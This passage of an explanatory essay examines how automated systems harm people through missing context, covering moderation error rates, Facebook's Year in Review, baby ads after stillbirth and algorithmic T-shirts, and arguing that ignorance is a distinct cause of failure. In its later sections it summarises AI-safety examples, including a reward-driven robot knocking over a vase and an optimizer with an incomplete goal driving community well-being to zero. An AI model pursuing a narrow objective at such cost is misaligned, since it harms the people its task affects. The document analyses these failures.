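Even if no post depended on hidden context, an accurate classifier could be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because violations are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a billion posts break the rules, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 950,000 of the one million violations and wrongly flag 9.99 million of the 999 million acceptable posts, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

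The table shows what happens if the classifier still catches 95% of violations but raises fewer false alarms.

| Share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950,000 | 99,900 | 90% |

The assumed rate of violations is realistic. Adult nudity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

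A platform can reduce false alarms by using a better classifier or by raising the threshold for flagging a post, though a higher threshold misses more violations. If raising it cut wrong flags to 0.01% of acceptable posts but caught only 60% of violations, 86% of the flags would be right, and 400,000 violations would stay up. The platform could also have a person review every flag, but at 30 seconds each, the 10.94 million flags in the first row would take about 91,000 hours.

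None of this helps when identical files deserve different treatment. Suppose 100 accounts upload the same execution video, 70 to glorify it and 30 to document it. A classifier that analyses only the file must give all 100 the same score, even if it recognises perfectly what the video shows. It can therefore either remove the 30 legitimate posts along with the propaganda or leave all 100 up. Handling such indistinguishable cases requires other information, such as the caption or the account's history, or a different action, such as a warning screen.

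Other information can also be misleading. Supporters of a militant group can call their channel an archive, just as a trader can post orders he means to cancel. Putting a post behind a warning screen instead of removing it depends less on knowing the uploader's purpose, but anyone who clicks through can still see the propaganda.

Published error rates may also miss this second kind of error. Meta measures accuracy by having people label a sample of removed posts, and it warns that the labellers sometimes make mistakes. A labeller who saw only Mark's photograph, without the messages to the doctor, could easily judge its removal correct.

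### The case for automation

Platforms reply that they have no practical alternative. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That is well over a billion a day. A company would need nearly 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day to spend ten seconds on each of a billion daily posts.

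Some of that material does serious harm. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the last quarter of 2025, and over 2 million involved shared images or videos of abuse (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). In December 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images. Matching suits known images of child abuse particularly well because hardly any context could make posting them acceptable.

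Automated systems can also wrongly leave posts up. Someone reported a sexually explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure to Meta, and the system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it. It closed the appeal the same way, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

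### Meta's change of policy and its results

In late 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, admitted that the company's error rates were "too high" (The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly*). In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would continue to search for illegal content and severe violations, but that the company would rely more on users' reports before acting on lesser ones. It also loosened some of its rules, including those on hateful speech.

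By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025). It then began publishing the worldwide share of removals that were correct. The table converts these shares into error rates.

| Period | Mistaken removals, Facebook | Mistaken removals, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (one rough estimate for Meta as a whole, excluding action against large spam attacks) | 10–20% | 10–20% |
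| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% | under 13% |
| End of June 2026 | about 9% | about 8% |

The number of mistakes in the United States fell much faster than the worldwide error rate. The figures cover different places and use different methods, but they suggest that Meta made fewer mistakes largely because it removed fewer posts, which did not require its software to have more information about each one.

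Meta still counted more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, that is about 570,000 a day, though less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes in the following quarter.

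SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, doubts that Meta's figures reflect what happens on its platforms, because the 2025 changes also altered how the company assesses violations such as hate speech. Hateful comments that the new rules permit no longer count as violations. This could help explain why Meta reports little change in most kinds of violation while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*).

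In October 2026 the Oversight Board criticized Meta for wrongly removing posts linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump and to Brazil's election, and Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). If Meta is right, these removals do not show that its software lacked context. Meta staff have separately complained that the language models now taking over moderation miss nuance, especially outside English (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

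Users also object to account bans, which can take away years of messages and photographs at once. The Board's first ruling on a ban, in June 2026, concerned an Instagram account that Meta had disabled in 2025 for threatening a journalist. The Board upheld the ban but criticized Meta for being slow to review the threats and to give the account holder due process (Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*).

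The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s own Oversight Board raises “due process concerns”* (2026). Many came from people who said they had lost accounts without an explanation or a working appeal, and that no human seemed to be involved (MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*). People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments don't measure how often Meta bans people by mistake. In July, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI often handled the appeals too.

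Analysing the same post with a second program adds no information about why somebody posted it. The Board recommended letting banned users explain themselves in writing, which could supply facts that are not in the file. But an explanation only helps if somebody is willing to act on it, and Google was unwilling to when Mark sent it the police's findings.

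## Automated memories, recommendations and products that hurt people by accident

Software can also hurt people by showing them the wrong thing. On 24 December 2014, Facebook showed the web designer Eric Meyer a photograph of his daughter Rebecca, who had died of brain cancer that June, on her sixth birthday. The photograph was in an advertisement for Year in Review, a feature that turned a user's posts from the past twelve months into an album. The caption read "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" Meyer had chosen not to make an album, but the advertisement kept appearing with new festive backgrounds.

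Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" in his essay of the same name. He accepted that nobody had meant to hurt him and that the code worked in the overwhelming majority of cases, when the picture showed a party or a holiday. The feature chose popular posts, and Shalby (2014) pointed out in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* that popularity meant engagement, whatever the circumstances. As with feeds ranked by engagement, a photograph could score highly because it was funny or heartbreaking.

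Meyer proposed two fixes. Facebook should not put a picture in the advertisement until it was sure the user wanted to see pictures from that year. It should also ask users whether they would like a preview, let those who declined choose between "ask me later" and "never again", and respect the answer.

The product manager, Jonathan Gheller, apologized to Meyer and told the *Washington Post* that the app "was awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer grief (reprinted in MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app*). He said the team would consider both suggestions for the following year, according to SorryWatch, a blog about apologies.

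Many readers blamed young, privileged programmers who had never suffered. Meyer rejected this explanation three days later in *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (Meyer, 2014), and apologized to the Facebook team for the outcry he had caused. He pointed out that two of the smartest and most caring people he knew had made a similar mistake with ThinkUp, a service that reported on people's use of social networks. It had sent him cheerful congratulations on his most popular link, which led to Rebecca's obituary. He concluded that good designers make this mistake too, because they plan for the case they have in mind rather than the worst one.

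A reader who commented on the first essay suggested an easy filter that would skip any photograph if at least 10% of its comments contain words such as "sorry" or "condolences". This would catch many pictures posted after a death. It would not have helped another reader, whose album featured a holiday photograph of himself, his wife and the man she later left him for, because people would have had no reason to offer condolences when the photograph was posted.

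### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the *Washington Post*, kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes and nursery goods after her son was stillborn in late 2018. In an open letter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and the credit-monitoring company Experian, she listed the signs of pregnancy that had attracted the advertisements, such as the hashtag #30weekspregnant. She also listed the signs that something had gone wrong: a search for "baby not moving" (CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued*), then three days of silence online, then a post with the word "stillborn" that drew 200 teardrop emoticons from her friends (The Bump's *Grieving Mom Pens Gut-Wrenching Letter to Tech Companies*).

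She searched on Google, so the companies she addressed may never have had that data. But the post and the teardrops were on social media, and the baby advertisements kept coming.

Brockell also tried to correct the advertisements by marking them "not relevant". She then began to get advertisements for nursing bras and pushchairs, and concluded that the software had treated her clicks as a sign that she had given birth to a healthy child (BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*). Her approaching due date could also explain the change. Maternity clothes stop being relevant after a stillbirth as well as a live birth, so the click alone could not show which had happened.

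About 24,000 pregnancies a year end in stillbirth in the United States, compared with nearly four million live births. An advertiser who assumes that a late pregnancy will end happily is therefore right more than 99% of the time. *Internet-Based Information Behavior After Pregnancy Loss* (Andalibi and Bowen, 2022) reports that about 20% of identified pregnancies end in loss, so the same assumption about a woman who has just had a positive test would be wrong about one time in five. Loss is common enough that designers could have foreseen it, yet the paper also reports that most pregnancy apps do not treat it as a possible outcome.

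Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologized to Brockell and pointed her to a setting that hides parenting ads, though he admitted the setting needed improvement. She found it unnecessarily complicated. When she blocked baby ads, she got ads for adoption instead (Inquirer's *Woman slams social media firms for baby ads after stillbirth*).

The problem persisted seven years later. In October 2025, the BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* reported that Facebook users could hide advertisements about wrestling, chocolate and board games but not pregnancy. Hayley Dawe, who had lost twins, marked pregnancy advertisements as spam and was still getting them three weeks later. Arturo Béjar, a senior employee who left Meta in 2021, said that the "mark as spam" button "was not connected to anything". Meta replied that its systems were not perfect and that it was still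 improving them.

In May 2026 the British MP Michelle Welsh wrote to Meta with the support of baby-loss charities and two medical royal colleges. Compton reports in *Meta baby ads are like 'a cot in your front room'* that Meta still had no separate category for pregnancy, only the one for parenting. Kathryn Lee, who lost twins in 2024, said that changing her settings and marking advertisements as spam had not stopped them. Ignorance explains the first advertisement a bereaved woman sees, but not those she sees after telling the company to stop.

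Tanya O'Carroll started seeing baby advertisements on Facebook in 2017, before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. She sued, and in March 2025 Facebook agreed to stop using her personal data to target advertisements at her. Other British users can pay £2.99 a month to see no advertisements.

### T-shirts that nobody had read

Facebook had a great deal of data about Meyer and Brockell, but the software behind one line of T-shirts had little more than a list of words. In March 2013, shoppers found a shirt on Amazon from the clothing company Solid Gold Bomb that read "Keep calm and rape a lot". The company apologized and withdrew the shirt. At noon the next day the company still had 8,425 T-shirts on sale, including "Keep calm and knife her", but two hours later none of its items could be bought (BBC's *Amazon row over 'rape' T-shirt*).

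Solid Gold Bomb used a script to combine verbs with short endings in the style of the British wartime slogan "Keep calm and carry on", and would print a shirt only when somebody ordered it. Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM AND RAPE A LOT t-shirt* (2013) quotes the writer Pete Ashton on how such a script probably worked: it picked a verb, added an ending, laid out the words, made a picture of the shirt, submitted it to Amazon and started again. Ashton counted 529,493 Solid Gold Bomb clothing items on the site.

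A shop that prints shirts in advance has to pay for them, so somebody normally looks at the slogan first, and the printer and the shop's staff see it too. Printing on demand removes these checks because an unsold design costs nothing. If a worker earns $15 an hour, even a five-second look costs about two cents, which may be more than the seller expects to earn from a design that will probably never sell. Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* explained that the business needs only a few successful designs among thousands.

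Checking would still have been quick if the company had done it at the right stage. Its founder, Michael Fowler, said the list started with 202,000 words and was cut to just over 700, taking account of length and appearance. At five seconds each, a person could read 700 words in an hour, whereas reading all 529,493 listings would take 735 hours. Someone reading the list would have caught "rape" but might have missed "hit", which is harmless until the script adds "her". To catch such combinations, a person could read the full slogans. If there were ten endings, reading all 7,000 slogans would take about ten hours.

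Fowler called the shirts "a computer error of my creation", according to HuffPost UK. But the script did what he had written it to do. It lacked general knowledge, since nothing in it represented what the words meant. A present-day language model has that knowledge and could check 7,000 slogans in minutes, but only if the seller decided to run the check.

### The new year-end recaps

Automated reviews of the year have since become routine. In December 2025, YouTube launched one alongside those from Spotify and Apple Music (Fortune, 2025). A list of songs is less likely to hurt than a photograph, but phones and photo services make recaps too. In the BuzzFeed News essay *My Phone Doesn't Realize My Mother Is Dead*, a writer describes her phone setting pictures from her mother's last illness to soothing music. Google (2025) advertised a Google Photos recap that includes a user's "top people".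 If this ranking depends on how often somebody appears, a parent photographed constantly in the last months of their life could come first, just as a favourite friend could. Google also lets users personalize the recap, but unless they can do so beforehand, their changes can only help after the first version has appeared.

Text written by AI does not necessarily bring more understanding. In *The Quantified Uselessness of the AI-Generated Year in Review*, Bhargava (2025) complained that AI-generated recaps can be a "celebratory pile of generative slop", citing one from the recording platform Riverside. The Riverside recap was pointless rather than cruel. The evidence that newer systems still hurt people is much stronger for advertising than for recaps.

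### What bereaved people want to see

Research suggests that a platform needs more than a good detector of deaths, because some reminders of a death are welcome. *He's Still There* (Akinyemi and Hassett, 2021), a study based on Facebook pages and interviews with bereaved users, found that posting about the dead and reading other people's replies helped users maintain a connection with the person who had died. More than 90 million people a day were using Facebook's Memories feature in 2018, and studies have generally found that such reminders improve well-being, even when some of the memories are sad.

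The comments under Meyer's essay show how much reactions vary. One woman's album began and ended with pictures of her dead father. Seeing them hurt, but she shared the album because it was true. Another reader's album started in April or May and left out February, when her mother died, and she felt that Facebook had erased her loss. Neither woman would have been happy with a filter that hid every death.

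Other painful memories are even harder to detect. For *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (2019), Pinter, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who were upset when Facebook showed them content about former partners. Blocking or unfriending often did not solve the problem, partly because couples share friends and relatives. Pinter describes a beach photograph that distressed one person even though the former partner was not in it, so a filter based on faces would have missed it. *Features like iPhone’s and Facebook’s ‘Memories’ can retraumatize survivors of abuse*, by Nicolette Little, finds that Facebook's filters, which use keywords and users' reactions, often let through pictures of abusers. These studies recruited people with bad experiences, so they can show how filters fail but not how often.

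### Why asking can beat predicting

To predict whether Meyer wanted an album, Facebook would have had to detect Rebecca's death and then work out how he felt about seeing her picture that week. Meyer already knew both, so Facebook could have asked him whether he wanted one. A yes-or-no question requires no model of grief, and it works equally well for divorce, illness and kinds of grief that nobody at Facebook has thought of.

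The disadvantage of asking first is that many people ignore questions. Suppose that a million people use a photo service and 50,000 of them do not want to see an album of their year. A filter catches 80% of these people but wrongly excludes 2% of the others. If the service asks first, everyone who does not want an album declines or ignores the question, but so do 40% of those who would have enjoyed one.

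| Method | People who see an unwanted album | People who miss an album they would have liked |
|---|---|---|
| Show everyone | 50,000 | 0 |
| Use the filter | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| Ask first | 0 | 380,000 |

Compared with the filter, asking spares 10,000 people an unwanted album, but another 361,000 people miss their album. Asking is the better choice if one unwanted album does more harm than about 36 missed ones. That seems likely when the picture shows a dead child and less likely when it shows a bad haircut. People who miss the album could also find it in a menu. But a company that counts only how many people share their albums will prefer to show albums to everyone.

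Default settings matter because few people change them. Meyer described the menu that could hide his advertisement as practically insider knowledge. Some bereaved people find it too much even to try changing their settings, and the Miscarriage Association's *Targeted advertising and how to stop it* suggests that they ask a relative or friend to do it for them. A platform can protect people who never touch their settings by asking first and showing nothing until they agree.

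Asking people first suits an annual album better than a feed with dozens of advertisements a day, because people would soon tire of answering. A platform could instead ask once, before it starts showing baby advertisements. But a woman who says yes in March may lose the pregnancy in April, so she needs an easy way to change her answer. Asking could not have prevented the T-shirts, because the people they offended were not the ones placing orders.

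Asking a question can also cause pain. Minton (2023), in *Stigmatization through marketing and societal factors after baby loss*, gives the example of forms that ask how many children somebody has, which can bring back a bereaved mother's grief. Meyer's question avoids most of this because it is only about whether the user wants a preview. Asking "Have you lost anyone this year?" would give Facebook more information but hurt far more people. When Andalibi and Bowen needed to know whether women who had lost a pregnancy had children, they let the women answer in their own words or skip the question, and two of the nine they interviewed gave no answer.

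## Whether ignorance of context is a distinct source of failure

Facebook's Year in Review worked as its programmers intended and pleased most of the people who used it. It hurt Eric Meyer because the software had no information about his daughter's death. A sceptic can instead blame a bad goal, since Facebook wanted people to share albums and should have cared more about not upsetting them. It matters which explanation is right because they call for different repairs.

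The argument for treating ignorance of context as a cause in its own right has three premises:

1. In some harms, the software met its specification and its goal was what its owners wanted.
2. In some of these harms, supplying a missing fact would have prevented the harm, with no bug to fix and no change of goal.
3. A cause that people can repair separately is a distinct cause.

If all three are true, ignorance is a distinct cause of some harms, though it need not be the only cause of any of them. Similarly, a fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, and firefighters can put it out by removing any one of them.

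The *repair test* applies this reasoning to a particular harm by identifying which single change, to the code, the goal or the knowledge, would have prevented it. A code repair makes the software do what its specification says. A goal repair changes what the system aims at, or the rule it follows, using only information it already has. A knowledge repair gives the system a new or corrected fact to use for its existing goal. All three may involve editing a program, so the test classifies a repair by what the edit supplies. The fact supplied in a knowledge repair must describe the situation rather than give an instruction. Otherwise nearly every failure would count as ignorance, because nearly any machine would behave well if it obeyed a message such as "don't do that now".

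### Gulls in the road

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that met all three premises. Programmers had instructed the cars not to hit obstacles, as any passenger would want. But the local gulls stood in the street and did not move, so the cars stopped. The cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Engineers later solved the problem by adding this knowledge.

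A *negative side effect* is an unwanted result of a system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended one. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a system can cause such effects even if its goal matches its user's, because no model of the open world is complete. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea registered the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and sucked it in. This problem became known only when people used the product in Asia.

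Another of their examples is harder to classify. A self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles may soak people on the pavement. If its goal is the shortest travel time, knowing about the pedestrians won't make it slow down, so the goal is at fault. If its goal is to drive as passengers and bystanders would wish, the problem may be that it doesn't know bystanders dislike being splashed. The broader the goal, the more the system has to know about what people want. However broad the goal is, the car also needs to know whether somebody is standing beside the puddle it is approaching.

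*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a similar distinction, sorting accidents by where the design process went wrong. In one group, the designer chose the wrong objective. In another, the designer had a way to judge the system's behaviour, but using it often was impractical. In a third, the objective was correct and the system would have behaved correctly with perfect beliefs, but its training data or model was inadequate. For example, a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap.

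### Malfunctions and insufficient functions in cars

Car makers already treat some of these failures separately from bugs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate safety standard for each. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronic system malfunctions. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when the system works without malfunctioning but its design or abilities are not good enough for the situation.

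An example of the second kind is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway (ISO, 2022). The system can't reliably tell signs from vehicles, even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 calls a limit of this kind a *performance insufficiency*, and the circumstances that expose it a *triggering condition*. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or weakness in the developers' specification. For example, a car may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

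Under ISO 26262, engineers try to prevent faults or control their effects, whereas under ISO 21448 they search for triggering conditions, test the car in known and unknown scenarios, and watch for incidents after it goes on sale. If they find a weakness, they can improve the system, restrict what it does or hand control to the driver. ISO 21448 states that these insufficiencies could be called "systematic faults", meaning faults in the design, but that they need measures of their own. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, so an engineer who followed only that standard could build the emergency brake without faults and it could still stop the car for road signs.

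The standards support only half of the argument, because they separate bugs from other failures but not ignorance from misspecification. An insufficiency of specification can also be a badly chosen number, such as a following distance that is too short, and a car with that flaw may have all the relevant information.

### Whether missing knowledge is a specification error

One view holds that ignorance of context is always a mistake in the specification and so is not a distinct source of failure. If a system needed a fact, its designers should have required the system to have it. Leveson's claim that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements seems to support this view. She writes that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it.

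But Leveson's account of these errors is mostly about knowledge. She says they arise when developers make incomplete or wrong assumptions about how the controlled system works or what the software has to do, or when they fail to provide for some states of the system or conditions in its environment. Calling the result a requirements error identifies the document in which the mistake appeared, but not whether the developers wanted the wrong thing or were wrong about the world. Developers who wanted the wrong thing need to talk to the people affected, while those who were wrong about the world need to test their assumptions, as Shell needed to test its new catalyst.

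A specification can also become wrong when the world changes, as Shell's catalyst did. And it can't contain situational knowledge. No document from 2016 could have recorded that a sensor on a particular Lion Air aircraft would read 21 degrees too high in October 2018. It could have required a way to detect such errors, and Boeing's failure to require one was a design mistake. That mistake and the aircraft's lack of information about the sensor both contributed to the crash, and another pilot or engineer could have prevented it by passing on the right information that morning.

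The objection is strongest on responsibility. A machine cannot be negligent, so when it lacks an obvious fact, the people who built or approved it are at fault. But even when it is clear who is responsible for the harm, an engineer still has to work out what information the machine lacked.

### Goals that leave out the harm

A more serious problem is that knowledge does not stop a system from causing harm if its objective gives that harm no weight. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the quickest path, the robot will probably knock it over. Better vision would not prevent this, because the robot gets no reward for avoiding the vase. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no value, so the system may do great damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

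*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a robot whose goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and increasing an attribute in its goal, so it would not have finished optimizing.

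Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal. The table shows this case from a made-up starting point, on the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

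| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| After full optimization of revenue and quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Best possible feed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Total value rises at first because the starting feed leaves some resources unused, then falls once the robot starts to take resources from diversity and well-being. The outcome can be far worse than in this table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes overall value below any given level, as long as a neglected attribute has enough room to fall. The main condition is roughly that overall value must fall if any attribute is pushed to an extreme.

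The failure in this model does not depend on the robot's ignorance, since the robot would sacrifice the community's well-being even with perfect information about it. But the designers' ignorance may explain why the goal is incomplete. In the example, revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. A company that wanted to include well-being would first have to find out how to observe it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the robot's goal at intervals to reflect current conditions, but this works only if somebody keeps track of the attributes the goal left out.

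A thought experiment about the Flash Crash illustrates the objection. Suppose the algorithm that sold 75,000 futures contracts had received complete information about the market, including the price, the waiting orders, each buyer's plans and the effect of its own sales, but still followed its rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume. It would have sold the same contracts at the same moments, because the rule used only the volume.

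Now suppose instead that the seller had replaced the rule with the goal of selling at the lowest average cost, but still gave the algorithm only volume data. In this made-up example, a fast sale costs $1 million on 98% of days and a slow one $3 million, because prices may drift during the wait. On the other 2%, buyers are scarce, and a fast sale costs $100 million and a slow one $5 million. Volume alone does not show which kind of day it is. A fast sale costs 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = $2.98 million on average and a slow one 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 5 = $3.04 million, so the algorithm still sells fast every time. If it also had data on prices and waiting orders, it could sell fast on ordinary days and slowly on the others.

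| Average cost of a sale | Information on volume only | Information on prices and waiting orders too |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: sell 9% of volume | $2.98 million | $2.98 million |
| Goal: lowest average cost | $2.98 million | $1.08 million |

In this example, neither repair helps alone, but together they save $1.90 million per sale. The objection is therefore right that knowledge can be useless without a suitable goal, but the reverse can also be true. The real algorithm probably needed only a new rule, because its software seems to have already used prices when placing orders.

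Other systems would have acted well with the same goals if they had received the missing fact. On both fatal 737 MAX flights, the true angle of attack would not have triggered MCAS, so correcting that input would have prevented the activation without any change to the system's goal or rule.

### Whether the authority is the real cause

All these systems would have done less damage if their owners had let them do less. An ignorant program that can't act is harmless, so the failures could be blamed on the decision to let the programs act. On this view, ignorance is normal for machines and needs no explanation.

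However, authority affects how much damage a wrong action does, not whether the action is wrong. MYCIN had no authority, and its advice on cholera would still have been wrong. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggest that the trend towards autonomous systems may amplify problems that can exist without it. A program that only makes recommendations can usually do only limited harm, whereas one that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

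The average loss per action is the probability that the action is wrong multiplied by the damage a wrong action does. If a system takes a wrong action once in 1,000 times and each wrong action costs $1 million, the average loss is $1,000 per action. Better knowledge that prevents 90% of the wrong actions cuts the loss to $100. A limit that reduces the damage from each wrong action by 90% has the same effect. Both factors are equally real causes of the loss, and an owner can choose the cheaper repair.

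Limits on a system's authority also protect against almost any cause of failure. A cap on Knight Capital's positions would have limited the damage from a bug. Several papers cited in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discuss limiting a system's optimization power (how hard it can pursue its objective) as a protection against wrong objectives. So when a limit prevents harm, that doesn't show whether the system had a bug, had a bad goal or lacked a fact it needed.

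### Distribution shift

Machine learning researchers may feel that they already have a name for the problem. *Distribution shift* means that the situations a system meets in use differ statistically from those in its training data. In the formal definition that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, use, X is the system's input and Y is the answer it should give, and there is a shift when

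P(X, Y | training) ≠ P(X, Y | use)

That is, some combinations of input and right answer are more or less common in use than they were in training.

A system can lack context even when there is no distribution shift. If the mix of accounts glorifying an execution video and accounts documenting it stayed the same as in the training data, a classifier that analyses only the file would still confuse them, and more training data of the same kind would not help.

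A shift can also occur when no fact about the situation is missing. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognize chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings. The paintings contain enough information for a person to name the objects, but the program hasn't learned to use it.

Sometimes a program does worse in a new place because it lacks a relevant variable. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) demonstrates this with 2018 census data. It describes a program trained on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, with their level of education deliberately left out. The program did worse in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated.

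Suppose that in each of two states, 80% of graduates and 50% of other people have jobs. If 20% of people in the first state and 40% in the second are graduates, then 56% of people in the first and 62% in the second have jobs. A program without data on education would estimate different chances of having a job for otherwise similar people in the two states, even though education has the same effect in both.

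When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new program, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70% without any training examples from Maryland.

The programs in two further experiments in the paper needed different fixes. One, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was correct for 66% of the general population. It already had each person's age but lacked examples of older people, and training it on all ages raised its accuracy to 73%. The other had learned from data that included all ages but too many young people. Giving more weight to the under-represented people in that data raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%. Distribution shift reduced the accuracy of all three programs, but only the one in the first experiment needed a new variable. The researchers created these shifts deliberately, so the experiments show that these causes of failure can occur separately,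 but not how often each occurs in practice.

Saisubramanian and colleagues list distribution shift as one of three reasons why a system may not know about its side effects. The others are that side effects are hard to identify in advance and that people's preferences are hard to describe. The term "distribution shift" also fits some machines poorly. A relay, Knight's router and MCAS did not learn from training data, so they had no training distribution to compare with the conditions they met. If the term covered any difference between what designers expected and what happened, it would describe nearly every accident and would not help identify a repair.

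### The repair test applied

The table shows the results of the repair test for six of the cases. Each "yes" is a judgement about what would probably have happened, and some of these judgements have better evidence than others.

| Case | Would a code repair have worked? | Would a new goal or rule have worked? | Would a missing fact have worked by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | No known bug | Probably: a price limit or a slower schedule | No: the rule used only volume |
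| Knight Capital | Yes: the new code on all eight servers | No | Yes: a working count of shares traded |
| MCAS | Doubtful: a bug hid the sensors' disagreement from the crew | Not needed | Yes: the true angle of attack |
| Engagement ranking | No | Partly: less weight on angry reactions | Unlikely: the goal might misuse it |
| Content removal | Rarely | For some posts, such as "Napalm Girl" | Often: who posted it and why |
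| Year in Review | No | Yes: show no photograph until the user agrees | Yes: whether the user wanted an album |

MCAS is the clearest case of ignorance. One sensor was faulty, but this was more than a hardware failure, because a controller that can check a faulty sensor against another does not have to act on its readings. Limiting MCAS's authority would probably also have prevented the crashes.

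Two repairs would have worked for Year in Review. Asking Meyer whether he wanted an album would have supplied the missing fact, and keeping photographs out of the advertisement until users agreed would have made that fact unnecessary. The repairs differ because each has a different drawback for the users who would have enjoyed the advertisement.

At Knight, restoring Power Peg's count of the shares would have fixed a bug by giving the program a fact it lacked. The two kinds of repair overlap here, so the sceptic can reasonably call the Knight case a bug. The other code repair, installing the new program on the eighth server, would have worked without giving Power Peg any new information.

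Ignorance of context explains some failures in content removal but not others. A classifier that confuses evidence of a war crime with propaganda needs information about the uploader, but keeping "Napalm Girl" up required a different rule. After Google refused to accept the police's findings about the father in San Francisco, more information did not help.

The Flash Crash and engagement ranking support the argument least, though they are among the best-known examples of narrow systems with enormous reach. In both, the rule was the first thing to change. Better information might then have made the new rule more effective, as in the thought experiment.

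The test also benefits from hindsight. Investigators can look for the one fact that would have prevented an accident, but designers must consider a huge number of facts that might matter, and they may be unaware of the right one. A "yes" in the last column means that knowing the fact would have been enough to prevent the accident, not that anyone could easily have thought of it.

### Robodebt and ignorance by choice

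Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder case, because officials could have found out what people actually earned each fortnight and chose not to. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the scheme compared these reports with the tax office's figures for the whole year. If the two did not match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the scheme spread the year's income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

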